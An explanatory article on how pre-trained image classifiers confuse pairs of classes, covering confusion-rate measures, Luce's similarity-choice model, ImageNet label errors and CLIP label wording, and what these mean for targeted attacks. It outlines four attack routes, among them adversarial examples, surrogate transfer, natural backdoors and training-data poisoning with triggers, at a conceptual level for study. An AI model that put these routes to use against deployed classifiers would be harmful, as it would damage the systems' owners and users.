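# Class confusion in pre-trained classifiers and what it means for targeted attacks

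## What are a confusion matrix and a targeted attack?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "truck". All classifiers make mistakes, and the mistakes are rarely spread evenly. A model may often mistake cats for dogs but almost never for trucks. Engineers tabulate these mistakes to find where a model is weak. People who study attacks are also interested in these tables, because an attacker who wants a cat labelled as a dog might succeed more easily if the model already tends to make that mistake.

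### One image on its way through a classifier

Before a neural network with only three classes can classify a photograph of a cat, software resizes and rescales the photograph into a grid of numbers. The network then passes the grid through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes these layers as successive representations of the input. The numbers that reach the last layer are the image's features. Nobody assigns them meanings by hand, though some may turn out to respond to fur and others to wheels. The part of the network that computes the features is called the backbone.

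The last layer turns the features into one score per class, called a logit. For each class, it multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Suppose the cat photograph gets logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and −1.0 for truck. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all three. Here the powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which give probabilities of about 70.5, 26 and 3.5 percent. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, in this case "cat". PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, has example code that follows the same steps for the models in its image library, torchvision. The code preprocesses the image, runs the model, applies softmax, takes the largest entry and looks up its name.

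Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the model predicts the class with the largest logit. The margin against a wrong class is the true class's logit minus that class's logit. In the example, the margin is 1.0 against dog and 3.0 against truck. If the margin against dog falls below zero and truck's logit stays below dog's, the model predicts "dog". Margins vary from image to image, even among images of cats.

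### What "pre-trained" adds

Training a network means adjusting its weights on labelled examples until its answers are mostly right. A pre-trained model is one that somebody else has already trained, usually on a large general dataset, and often published. Torchvision's classifiers were trained on ImageNet-1K, which *Pretrained Models*, a university tutorial, describes as 1.2 million images in 1000 classes. For ResNet-50, a common network design, PyTorch lists two sets of weights, with accuracies of 76.130 and 80.858 percent. Even the better set mislabels almost one test image in five, which leaves plenty of errors to tabulate. A table of errors made with one set of weights describes only that set, not ResNet-50 in general.

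When a model's weights are public, anyone can run it on labelled images and count its mistakes. An attacker can therefore build the same confusion matrix as the owner without querying the system under attack.

Many users fine-tune such a model before deploying it, which means they continue the training on a smaller dataset of their own, often with a new last layer for new classes. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that growing reliance on pre-trained models makes organisations more vulnerable. The original confusion matrix cannot carry over cell by cell when the classes change, since a model that sorts chest X-rays has no cat or dog class. But the features can carry over, and if two diseases produce nearly the same features, every model built on that backbone may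 struggle to tell them apart.

There is decent evidence for shared mistakes in general. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, counted the images that one network got right and another got wrong. Two networks fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights differed in this way less often than a fine-tuned network and one trained from scratch. Their features were also far more alike, although less so towards the output. On chest X-rays, a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1 was 0.82 in an early block of layers and 0.16 in the last one. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) reports experiments in which pairs of models with many features in common also made many of the same mistakes.

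*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) uses invented numbers to show why models that share a backbone are more likely to fail together. In its example, half of all backbones lead to models that get a certain image wrong 40 percent of the time, and the other half lead to models that never do. Three models on three independently trained backbones each err with probability 0.2, so all three err together with probability 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. If all three share one backbone, that probability rises to half of 0.4³, or 3.2 percent. Repeating only the fine-tuning does not generally fix a blind spot that comes from the backbone.

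None of this settles whether relatives confuse the same pair of classes. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) examines how strongly the errors of fine-tuned relatives are correlated, but for these models it uses average error over whole test sets, which doesn't show which classes are confused. Researchers also disagree about how much of a backbone's behavior survives fine-tuning. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that biases tend to persist even when the new data lacks them. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) agrees that fine-tuned models can inherit biases, but it also reports the opposing view that new data will overwrite them. Fine-tuned relatives may therefore share a confusion, but this has to be tested.

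### Reading a confusion matrix

The table of mistakes is a confusion matrix. Researchers first drew up such tables in studies of how people perceive sounds, and early machine-learning researchers took them over. Here is an invented one, for a classifier that has seen 100 cats, 100 dogs and 100 trucks. Each row is a true class and each column is a predicted class. (Some texts swap the two, so it pays to look at the labels first.)

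| True class | Predicted cat | Predicted dog | Predicted truck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 80 | 18 | 2 | 100 |
| Dog | 9 | 90 | 1 | 100 |
| Truck | 1 | 4 | 95 | 100 |

The cat row shows that the model labelled 80 of the 100 cats correctly, 18 as dogs and 2 as trucks. The dog column shows that the model labelled 112 pictures as dogs, 22 of them wrongly. The model made 35 mistakes in all, so well over half of them were pictures wrongly labelled "dog". This makes "dog" an absorbing class, which is a class that receives more errors than it would if they were spread evenly.

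Each off-diagonal cell counts one kind of mistake. The cell in the cat row and the dog column holds 18, a confusion rate of 18 percent, while the cell for dogs classified as cats holds only 9. The two cells for a pair of classes can differ, and this matters because an attacker always wants to move an input in one particular direction, such as from cat to dog. Overall accuracy, 265 out of 300 or about 88 percent, doesn't show which classes are confused or in which direction.

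The matrix describes clean confusion if nobody has tampered with the inputs or the training data. The same table for inputs that an attacker has altered is an adversarial confusion matrix, and the two matrices can look quite different.

### Untargeted and targeted attacks

Let y be the true class of an image and f(x′) the model's output for the altered image x′. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class (f(x′) ≠ y). A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a specific wrong class t that the attacker chose beforehand (f(x′) = t). ImageNet has 1000 classes, so 999 outputs satisfy the first condition and only one satisfies the second.

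Results for one kind of attack, targeted or untargeted, are a poor guide to the other. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, trained 352 classifiers on public backbones and found that an attacker who knows only the backbone can often do nearly as well as one with full access. But they counted any wrong answer as a success, so their figures don't measure how often an attack would make a classifier label a cat as a dog in particular. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026), which also deals with attacks through public backbones, counts an attack as a success only if the classifier gives the intended label.

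Papernot and colleagues divide targeted attacks into two kinds. In targeted misclassification, the attacker needs a specific output and may start from any input, including meaningless speckles. In source/target misclassification, the attacker starts from a specific input, such as a picture of a cat, and needs a specific wrong answer. This second kind corresponds to a cell of the confusion matrix, because each cell pairs a true class with a predicted class. The true class of the input is called the source class, and the wrong class the attacker wants is called the target class. Some papers use "target" for the attacked image or model, which makes their tables easy to misread.

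### Four routes to a targeted error

An attacker can try to get from a source class to a target class in four ways.

1. Altering an input with access to the model. An attacker who has the weights can compute how a small change to each pixel would shift the logits, and then adjusts the pixels of one image until the target class has the highest score. The altered image is an adversarial example, and a person looking at it usually still sees a cat.
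2. Altering an input on a surrogate. An attacker who cannot inspect the model crafts the adversarial example on a substitute, the surrogate, and then submits it to the real system. A targeted attack of this kind works only if the real system makes the same wrong choice as the surrogate.
3. Finding a fixed pattern. Here the attacker looks for one patch or faint overlay that sends many different images to the target class. When such a pattern works on a model that nobody has poisoned it is a natural backdoor, or, as Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) put it in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, a "ghost" backdoor.
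4. Poisoning the training data. The attacker changes some of the training examples or their labels, so that the finished model makes the chosen error. In a backdoor attack the poisoned examples carry a mark, the trigger, and the model behaves normally until the trigger appears in an input.

What a clean confusion matrix tells us about the attacked model depends on the type of attack. If the attacker has full access to the model and alters its inputs, the matrix describes the model under attack. If the attacker uses a surrogate, the surrogate and the target each have their own matrix, and the attacker may have seen only one. Poisoning changes the model itself, so a matrix measured beforehand describes a different model from the one the victim will use.

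The fixed pattern and the trigger are also less alike than they look. Gao and colleagues point out that a poisoner can pick any trigger, whereas the fixed pattern depends on the model. An attacker searching for a fixed pattern has to exploit weaknesses the model already has, while a poisoner can create new ones. This gives some reason to expect that existing confusion matters less for backdoors.

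### Does a large cell mean an easy attack?

A large cell shows that a mistake already happens, with no attacker involved. But does it show that the mistake is easy to force?

If a model mistakes 18 of 100 cats for dogs without an attack, many of the cats it gets right are probably close to the border too, so a small change to the image should be enough to make the model answer "dog". The confusion matrix can't confirm this because it records only final answers. A cat image whose "cat" score exceeds its "dog" score by 0.1 adds one to the same diagonal cell as an image with a margin of 10.

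Two classifiers can each take 18 cats in 100 for dogs, and so have the same value in that cell of the confusion matrix, but differ in how easy they are to attack. In the first, the correctly labelled cats might have margins of around 0.5 against dog. In the second, the 18 mistakes might be odd photographs, badly lit or with the cat half hidden, while the remaining cats have margins of around 8. If the logits respond about equally strongly to changes in the pixels, an attacker who may alter images only slightly has a much easier time with the first classifier. But the attacker can change the logits only by changing pixels, and the effect can vary between images. A margin of 1 may vanish after an invisible change to one image and survive a large change to another. Papernot and colleagues therefore define the attacker's problem as finding the smallest change to the input that makes the model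 output the chosen class.

The meaning of "easy" also depends on the route. For an altered input, it can mean that a small change is enough, or that the targeted success rate (the share of attacked inputs that end up in the target class) is high when the size of the change is capped. For an attack built on a surrogate, it means that many of the altered inputs reach the target class on the other model. A fixed pattern is easy to exploit if it is small and still moves most of a class's inputs into the target class, and poisoning is easy if a few bad training examples are enough. A pair of classes could be easy to attack by one of these measures and hard by another.

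## How is confusion between two classes measured?

The simplest measure of confusion between two classes is the count in one cell of the confusion matrix, but counts depend on how many images of each class the test set contains. Suppose it contains 1,000 cats and 100 dogs, and the model labels 50 of the cats "dog" and 20 of the dogs "cat". The cat-to-dog count is larger, even though the model mislabels a larger share of the dogs. Dividing each cell by its row total corrects for class size and gives the confusion rate p(i→j), the share of class i that the model labels as class j. In this example, p(cat→dog) is 0.05 and p(dog→cat) is 0.20.

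### Keeping the direction

Researchers often start by averaging the two confusion rates for a pair of classes. In the earlier table of cats, dogs and trucks, averaging 0.18 and 0.09 gives 0.135, which is wrong for an attacker in either direction. Asking people how alike two classes look doesn't recover the difference between the rates, because a table of judged similarities is necessarily symmetric, as *A neural network walks into a lab* (2020) points out.

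Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, kept the direction. They compared people with neural networks on photographs from 16 categories, degraded in twelve ways such as added noise, lower contrast and rotation, and computed three measures from each matrix of rates:

- Breadth is the share of class pairs whose two rates differ at all.
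- Strength is the average difference among the pairs that differ.
- The Frobenius index divides the overall size of the differences by the overall size of the errors. Each size is the square root of a sum of squares over the off-diagonal cells.

All three pairs in the cat, dog and truck table differ, by 0.09, 0.03 and 0.01. So breadth is 1, strength is about 0.043 and the Frobenius index is about 0.65.

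The networks had a breadth of 0.535 and a strength of 0.141, compared with 0.712 and 0.042 for people. So the networks made one-way errors on fewer pairs, but those errors were more than three times as lopsided. The Frobenius index can miss differences in breadth and strength. Some networks trained on degraded pictures matched people on the index but had lower breadth and equal or lower strength.

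One weakness of breadth is that it tends to rise with the number of trials. Caglar and colleagues count a pair as asymmetric if its rates differ by more than 10⁻¹², so a single stray error is enough. After a check, they attributed the low breadth of individual human observers to the smaller number of trials per person. Strength is more useful for studying attacks, since an attacker would look for a large rate in one direction.

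### Classes that collect errors

Column totals show how often the model wrongly predicts each class. In the earlier table, the model mislabelled 20 cats, 10 dogs and 5 trucks. Each had two possible wrong labels, so if the errors were spread evenly, the model would label 10 of those cats and 2.5 of those trucks "dog".

| Class | Wrong images received | Expected under an even spread |
|---|---|---|
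| Cat | 10 | 7.5 |
| Dog | 22 | 12.5 |
| Truck | 3 | 15 |

"Dog" receives 9.5 more than its share and "cat" 2.5 more, a difference that a few images could produce by chance. If the classes had different numbers of images, the calculation would have to use rates instead of counts.

Caglar and colleagues found that the networks' errors above chance fell on about five of the 16 classes on average, and that which class received the most errors depended on the kind of degradation. The networks scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a measure of how consistently the same class received the most errors, while people scored 0.73. A class that receives many errors on noisy pictures may therefore not do so on clean ones.

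### Using the probabilities as well as the answers

In the ordinary confusion matrix, the cat photograph from the first section, with probabilities of 70.5 percent for cat, 26 percent for dog and 3.5 percent for truck, counts only as a cat. A soft confusion matrix uses all three probabilities. *Enhancement Encoding* (2022) defines the cell in row i and column j as the sum of the probabilities that the model gives class j over all images of class i. In the cat row, the photograph therefore adds 0.705 to the cat cell, 0.26 to the dog cell and 0.035 to the truck cell. Dividing the dog and truck cells in that row by the number of cat images gives the mean probability of each wrong class.

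*Using machine learning metrics to provide deeper insights into the performance* (2026) takes the same approach to models that predict people's choices, and advises researchers in that field to prefer probabilities to single answers. For images, using probabilities helps most when errors are rare. If a model labels all 100 test cats correctly, the "dog" and "truck" entries in the cat row of the ordinary matrix are both zero, but the soft matrix may still show that "dog" gets far more probability than "truck".

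Mean probabilities depend on how confident the model is in general. Engineers often adjust this confidence by dividing all logits by a constant called the temperature. With a temperature of 2, the photograph's logits of 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0 become 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of "dog" rises from 26 to 33 percent. The predicted label stays the same, so the ordinary confusion matrix does too, as Caglar and colleagues note. A difference in mean probabilities between two models may therefore reflect only a difference in temperature.

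Calibration doesn't fully solve this. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that 70 percent of the images it gives a 0.7 chance of being cats are cats. Suppose a model can't distinguish between the photographs in a blurred set that is 70 percent cats and 30 percent dogs. If it gives each one 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, it is perfectly calibrated on the set, and it answers "cat" every time. No cat is classified as a dog, so p(cat→dog) is 0, but the soft matrix has 0.3 in that cell. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) makes the general point that the soft matrix may never converge to the true one, even for a perfectly calibrated classifier, though it is the better estimate when there are few samples.

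A mean also doesn't show how much the probabilities vary between images. A mean probability of 0.18 for "dog" across 100 cat images can come from 18 images that get a probability of 1 and 82 that get 0, or from 100 images that each get 0.18. The model classifies every cat as somewhat doglike only in the second case, and a researcher has to check the probabilities for individual images to tell which case applies.

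### Separating similarity from bias

A model can label many dogs as cats because the two look alike to it, or because it answers "cat" too readily in general. The confusion rate mixes the two. Psychologists met the same problem in experiments where people named letters that flashed up briefly, and many of them turned to a choice model that R. Duncan Luce had proposed. It gives every pair of classes a similarity s(i,j) and every class a response bias b(j), and combines them as follows:

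p(i→j) = b(j)·s(i,j) / Σₖ b(k)·s(i,k)

The sum in the denominator runs over all classes k, so each row adds up to 1. Similarity is symmetric, so s(i,j) = s(j,i), and each class has a similarity of 1 with itself. Biases are positive, and only their ratios matter, since scaling them all by the same factor changes nothing. The formula resembles softmax, with b·s in place of e raised to the logit, but it describes the answers for a whole class rather than for one image.

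Both quantities can be worked out from four cells. Call the denominator for row i D(i). Then:

- p(i→i) = b(i) / D(i) and p(j→j) = b(j) / D(j)
- p(i→j) = b(j)·s(i,j) / D(i) and p(j→i) = b(i)·s(i,j) / D(j)

Multiply the two error rates, then divide by the product of the two correct rates. The biases and denominators cancel and leave s(i,j)², so

s(i,j) = √[ p(i→j)·p(j→i) / ( p(i→i)·p(j→j) ) ]

For the bias, divide each error rate by the correct rate in its own row. This gives s(i,j)·b(j)/b(i) for row i and s(i,j)·b(i)/b(j) for row j. In the ratio of the two, the similarity cancels:

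b(j)/b(i) = √[ p(i→j)·p(j→j) / ( p(i→i)·p(j→i) ) ]

Another hypothetical classifier labels 20 percent of dogs as cats and 10 percent of cats as dogs, and labels 76 percent of dogs and 80 percent of cats correctly. The similarity is √(0.20 × 0.10 / (0.76 × 0.80)), or about 0.18. The bias towards "cat" over "dog" is √(0.20 × 0.80 / (0.76 × 0.10)), or about 1.45. The ratio of wrong to right answers within the pair is about 0.26 for dogs and 0.125 for cats, but would be about 0.18 for both without the bias.

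Suppose a second classifier has the same dog row but labels only 1 percent of cats as dogs and gets 95 percent of cats right. Its dog-to-cat rate is still 20 percent, but the similarity drops to about 0.05 and the bias rises to 5. If similarity and bias affect attacks differently, the two classifiers should respond differently to attacks even though their dog-to-cat rates are the same.

The similarity formula also appears outside Luce's model. Rustom, Öğmen and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization*, give it as the psychologist Roger Shepard's measure of generalisation, which falls steadily with distance in a map of how animals or people represent things. They looked for a similar decline inside AlexNet, an early image network, trained on 15 kinds of animals. They plotted how strongly the network's output for a category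 responded to each image against the image's distance from a category centre. The expected pattern did not appear when they used the ordinary average as the centre. It appeared when they searched for centres that would produce it, so the result is weak evidence that similarity computed from a confusion matrix corresponds to a distance inside a network.

### Where Luce's model fails

Four cells always give a similarity and a bias, so a single pair can't show whether the model is right. Three classes can. If the model holds, the three rates around a loop must have the same product in both directions:

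p(i→j)·p(j→k)·p(k→i) = p(i→k)·p(k→j)·p(j→i)

Both sides contain the same biases, similarities and denominators. In the cat, dog and truck table, multiplying the rates for cat to dog, dog to truck and truck to cat gives 0.18 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.000018. The opposite direction gives 0.02 × 0.04 × 0.09, or 0.000072, four times as much. Two of the cells hold a single image each, so the difference could be due to chance, but the same rates in a larger test set would rule the model out.

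Statisticians call the property behind this test quasi-symmetry. Roughly, a table is quasi-symmetric if it is lopsided only because some classes are more common or more popular as answers. *Quasi-symmetry and geometric marginal homogeneity* (2025) offers a measure of departure from quasi-symmetry that starts at 0 and has no upper limit. Real data are often not quasi-symmetric. De Soete (1984), in *On the Validity of Luce's Similarity Choice Model for Confusion Data*, tested ten published confusion matrices, found systematic violations and concluded that Luce's model is not universally applicable.

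Keren and Baggen (1981), in *Recognition models of alphanumeric characters*, describe more problems from the letter experiments. If either error cell is empty, the similarity comes out as 0 and the bias as 0 or undefined. Problems also arise with classes that viewers usually get wrong. In one experiment, people took the letter M for an H 39 percent of the time and recognised it only 11 percent of the time. When viewers make enough of these errors on both classes in a pair, the formula gives a similarity above 1, which would mean that each class resembles the other more than itself. Researchers can cap the value at 1, but Keren and Baggen call such fixes largely arbitrary.

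They also doubt that bias and similarity are really separate. In one letter experiment, a letter's bias had a correlation of −0.73 with its average similarity to the other letters. Two experiments with the same alphabet produced quite different patterns of bias, which would be odd if bias were a stable preference for certain answers. Bias might just be an error term that captures the remaining asymmetry.

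A good fit is limited evidence for the model, partly because the model has so many free parameters. It uses 350 to predict 676 cells for 26 letters, and would need 500,499 for ImageNet's 1000 classes. Nosofsky (1985), in *Luce's choice model and Thurstone's categorical judgment model compared*, describes a version with fewer parameters for stimuli that lie along one scale, in which the similarity of two distant stimuli is the product of the similarities between neighbours. That version does not suit classes such as animals and household objects, which have no such order. *On the Dangers of Averaging Across Subjects* warns that the model often fits averaged data very well even if it fits none of the individuals, probably because averaging makes the data more symmetric. Averaging the matrices of several networks before fitting the model could have the same effect.

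For attacks, the two numbers are best treated as a description of one pair of classes in one classifier. They help distinguish mutual confusion from one-way confusion, even if the model isn't entirely true.

### A million cells and fifty images per class

ImageNet has 1000 classes, so its confusion matrix has 999,000 off-diagonal cells, one for each ordered pair of different classes. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) explain in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that researchers usually measure errors on the validation set because the test set's labels aren't public. The validation set has 50,000 images, or 50 per class. The better of PyTorch's two ResNet-50 models is 80.858 percent accurate, so it would make about 9,570 mistakes on them. Even if every mistake landed in a different cell, more than 99 percent of the off-diagonal cells would be empty.

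An empty cell puts only a loose upper limit on the true error rate. If the model makes a certain mistake with probability p, the chance of not seeing it in 50 independent images is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which is 5 percent when p is about 0.058. Zero errors in 50 images are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 5.8 percent, at the usual one-sided 95 percent level. The average off-diagonal rate for this ResNet-50 is only about 0.02 percent, so the model could confuse some pairs with empty cells hundreds of times as often as the average pair.

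Rates estimated from only a few errors are also imprecise. Three errors in 50 images give a rate of 6 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 1.3 to 16.5 percent. The largest cells in the whole matrix will also include some that are large by chance. If 1,000 pairs each have a true rate of 2 percent, about 18 will show four or more errors in 50 images, an apparent rate of at least 8 percent. A researcher who picks pairs for an attack experiment should therefore choose them on one set of images and measure their rates on another.

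One remedy is to pool classes. More than a tenth of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, so the validation set has over 5,000 pictures of dogs. If a model labels none of 5,000 dogs as any kind of cat, the upper bound on the dog-to-cat rate falls to about 0.06 percent. But this rate is an average over all breeds, and it can be low even if the model mislabels one long-haired breed as a cat fairly often. That matters because an attacker starts from a picture of one breed.

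Caglar and colleagues pooled classes into 16 broad categories for their main comparison. For 15 newer networks, they also combined mild and severe versions of each kind of degradation because the separate matrices were too sparse. For all 1000 classes, they used corrupted images, which produce more errors, but only some conditions had enough errors to analyse. In those conditions, the errors were concentrated on roughly 4 to 24 effective receiving classes, compared with about 46 in a simulated reference with widely spread errors. This supports the view that errors cluster even when there are many classes, but the evidence comes from corrupted images. They also say that the data at this scale can't determine the full pattern of directions.

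Another way to deal with empty cells is smoothing, which adds a small number to every cell before computing the rates. If a row has 1000 cells and 50 real images, adding 0.01 to each cell is equivalent to adding ten images. A class with 40 correct answers then drops from 80 percent to about 67, and the difference goes to the wrong classes. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) reports the same effect in smoothed ImageNet matrices, with smaller diagonal cells and larger off-diagonal ones. The full matrices were still useful for revising old predictions with a newer model. With enough images to re-evaluate, they led to much better accuracy than a version that used only the accuracy of each class. So noisy off-diagonal cells can carry information when a method uses all of them together, which is less demanding than estimating the confusion between one chosen pair correctly.

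Mean probabilities help because each image contributes to all 1000 cells of its row. Softmax also never gives a probability of exactly zero, so Luce's formulas always return a value. But that value still depends on the softmax temperature, and a similarity computed from mean probabilities shouldn't be compared with one computed from counts.

### When the labels are text

Some classifiers, such as OpenAI's CLIP, have no fixed last layer. CLIP has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. To classify a photograph, a user writes a label for each class, and the program picks the label whose numbers best match the image's. This is called zero-shot classification when the model was not trained on that list of classes. The labels' numbers replace the last layer's weights, so rewording a label changes the classifier.

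Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, an open-source counterpart, on ImageNet's training images. For three of the classes the rates, in percent, were as follows, with the remainder of each row going to other classes:

| Original label | Predicted tiger | Predicted tiger cat | Predicted tabby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 99.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Tiger cat | 23.8 | 6.9 | 57.2 |
| Tabby | 0 | 8.5 | 76.4 |

For "tabby" and "tiger cat", Luce's formulas give a similarity of 0.96, close to the maximum, and a bias of about 8.6 towards "tabby". This fits what the words mean, since a tiger cat is a striped cat and most striped cats are tabbies. The formulas don't work for "tiger cat" and "tiger". The model classifies nearly a quarter of the tiger cats as tigers but none of the tigers as tiger cats, so the similarity comes out as 0. Kisel and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the dataset, where many of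 the pictures in the "tiger cat" class are of tigers. The count of tiger cats classified as tigers therefore mostly measures labelling mistakes, and more images would only measure those mistakes more precisely.

The wording of labels can matter even more than overlap in their meanings. Kisel and colleagues report that accuracy on "sorrel", a reddish-brown horse that shares its name with a plant, rose from 0 to 98 percent when the label changed. Renaming "coffee maker" to "coffeepot" also improved results for "espresso machine", whose label stayed the same. The model chooses one label for each image, so changing one label can affect the results for other classes. The validation images for "canoe" all show kayaks, and the model classifies every one correctly when the label is "kayak". ImageNet also has two classes called "crane", a bird and a machine. If both were labeled just "crane", they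 would get identical scores on every image.

There is no reliable way to choose the wording of prompts. *Page image classification for content-specific data processing* (2025) tried several sets of category descriptions on images of document pages, with different versions of CLIP. One version did best with detailed descriptions, at 50 percent accuracy, and another with short ones, at 42 percent. Accuracy didn't clearly depend on either the version or the set of descriptions. Prompts can also change which mistakes a model makes. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) builds prompts from a hierarchy of classes to make the errors less severe. In some of its examples, the predicted class changes with the prompt, between pairs such as takoyaki and crab cakes.

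A researcher can find out how much of CLIP's confusion between two classes comes from the wording of their labels by keeping its image network and training an ordinary last layer on the output. *From What to How* (2025) compared this kind of trained layer with matching images to text, using both short labels and longer descriptions. Text matching was significantly worse where a label's meaning was ambiguous, but it was less easily misled by spurious cues in the images. If two classes are still confused with the trained layer, rewording their labels probably won't separate them.

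## Which classes do trained models confuse, and why does one absorb another?

CIFAR-10 is a popular test set of colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes. It has 1,000 test images per class, so researchers can estimate the confusion rate for each pair without pooling classes. Networks confuse cats and dogs more than any other pair. The small network in *Deep Learning* (2018), a tutorial for mathematicians, labelled 146 of the 1,000 test cats "dog". With dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, it still mislabelled 135 cats as dogs. Another small network, in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019), labelled 9 percent of cats as dogs and about 9.8 percent of dogs as cats.

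Cats and dogs are the most confused pair in very different networks. In *Causal Explanations of Image Misclassifications*, Bennett and Min (2020) trained six well-known architectures on CIFAR-10, including ResNet-50. Cats and dogs had the two highest error rates in all six. The rate for cats ranged from 10.6 to 18.9 percent, compared with 3.0 to 5.3 percent for cars. Every network confused cats with dogs, and cars with trucks, in both directions. *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (2026) studies networks that learn layer by layer, without backpropagation. Cat was the hardest class in all seven of its variants, and confusion between cats and dogs dominated the errors in each. People seem to make similar mistakes. In *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2018), the confusion matrices of the stronger networks were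 close to the human one.

Bennett and Min report that in all six networks, a larger share of frog errors went to "cat" than of cat errors to "frog". This doesn't show that frogs are mistaken for cats more often than cats are for frogs, because cats have far more errors. In their ResNet-50, 6.2 percent of frogs and 18.9 percent of cats got a wrong label. If 30 percent of the frog errors went to "cat" and 10 percent of the cat errors went to "frog", each confusion would affect about 1.9 percent of its class.

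### ImageNet's errors, checked by hand

The pair of classes that a good model confuses most is much harder to identify on ImageNet. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) studied ViT-3B, which has about 3 billion weights and 89.5 percent accuracy. The study used 20,000 validation images that could each have several correct labels, because experts had already judged many earlier models' answers for them. ViT-3B still made 676 apparent mistakes, and a panel of five reviewed them all. The panel found that in 298 cases the model was right, the answer was unclear or the original label was faulty, which left 378 mistakes.

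Those mistakes hardly cluster. The two most confused pairs were American chameleon with green lizard, and Madagascar cat with indri (both lemurs). Each came up five times, counting both directions, while most of the confused pairs came up only once or twice. If the 20,000 images were split evenly over the classes, five mistakes would be about one in eight of the images in a pair. That is a high rate, but five cases are too few to measure it well.

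The panel attributed most of the mistakes, 64 percent, to fine distinctions between classes, such as two breeds of dog. In another 14 percent, the picture showed something that isn't in ImageNet but resembles a class that is, like a chinchilla that the model labelled "hamster". Misleading context accounted for 14 percent and unusual examples of a class for 8 percent. The panel also judged that about 41 percent of the mistakes would be obvious to a person who knows the classes. In one of these, the model labelled pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle".

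A second model, Greedy Soups, correctly classified 209 images that ViT-3B got wrong and misclassified 170 that ViT-3B got right. These counts are from before the panel reviewed Greedy Soups' new answers. After the review, both models had about the same mix of error types. So two strong models can fail for the same kinds of reasons on largely different images.

The most thorough check of the labels so far is *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026). Seven trained annotators went through the whole validation set with help from several models and drew a box around each object that stood out. A third of the images showed objects from more than one class. The original label was wrong for about 12 percent of the images, including the 3.8 percent that contained no ImageNet object. In an earlier round on 625 of the classes, described in *Multimodal Large Language Models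 as Image Classifiers* (2026), annotators had found more than one class in about 40 percent of images, so the share depends on which classes the annotators look at and how small an object they count.

The share of wrong labels is probably well above 12 percent in the off-diagonal cells of a confusion matrix, because those cells contain the images on which model and label disagree. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) looked at ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that models tend to get wrong, half of which come from ImageNet. Human raters in an earlier project had rejected every label they were offered for 39 percent of the ImageNet images that the paper matched, compared with 6 percent for the whole validation set. The evidence on ImageNet-A, another hard collection, is mixed. Volkov and colleagues estimate an error rate of at least 14.8 percent on the images where two strong models agree, almost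 six times the rate for comparable ImageNet images, but *Hard or Mislabeled?* finds no measurable excess of wrong labels in ImageNet-A.

### Labels that overlap

Some confusions occur because two classes mean the same thing. Kisel and colleagues found that OpenCLIP labelled 44.6 percent of ImageNet's "laptop" training images "notebook", and 17.2 percent of its "notebook" images "laptop". ImageNet also has the classes "sunglasses" and "sunglass". "Sunglass" was meant for lenses that focus sunlight to start a fire, but its pictures show ordinary sunglasses. Kisel and colleagues counted 151 classes with such problems. OpenCLIP's accuracy on them was 73 percent, compared with 87 percent on the rest.

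In other cases the names differ in meaning but the pictures don't match them. An expert who relabelled four classes of weasel-like animals for the same study found only one black-footed ferret among the 50 validation images of "black-footed ferret". Four-fifths of the pictures showed domestic ferrets, which have no class of their own in ImageNet. Domestic ferrets also made up 40 percent of the "polecat" class. A model may therefore confuse these two classes because of mislabelled images, even if it can tell the animals apart.

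A researcher can test how much of a model's confusion comes from overlapping labels by accepting every valid label and seeing which errors disappear. The usual labels for this are ReaL. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) created them by having five people judge each label that a group of models proposed for an image. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) used ReaL to sort a ResNet-50's confusions. It examined the classes that heavy random cropping during training harmed most, leaving out animals because their labels are less reliable.

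| Type of confusion | Example | Images of one class that also have the other label | Share of confusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine distinction | Frying pan and wok | 9% | about 53% |
| Objects that appear together | Seashore and sandbar | 64% | about 21% |
| Same or nearly the same meaning | Sunglass and sunglasses | 87% | about 16% |
| Unrelated | Bath towel and pillow | None | about 10% |

When every valid label counts as correct, most of the errors between seashore and sandbar disappear, as do most of those between the two kinds of sunglasses, but most of the errors between frying pan and wok remain. Overlap between labels therefore explains a large minority of these confusions, though the shares might differ for animals or for classes that cropping doesn't hurt.

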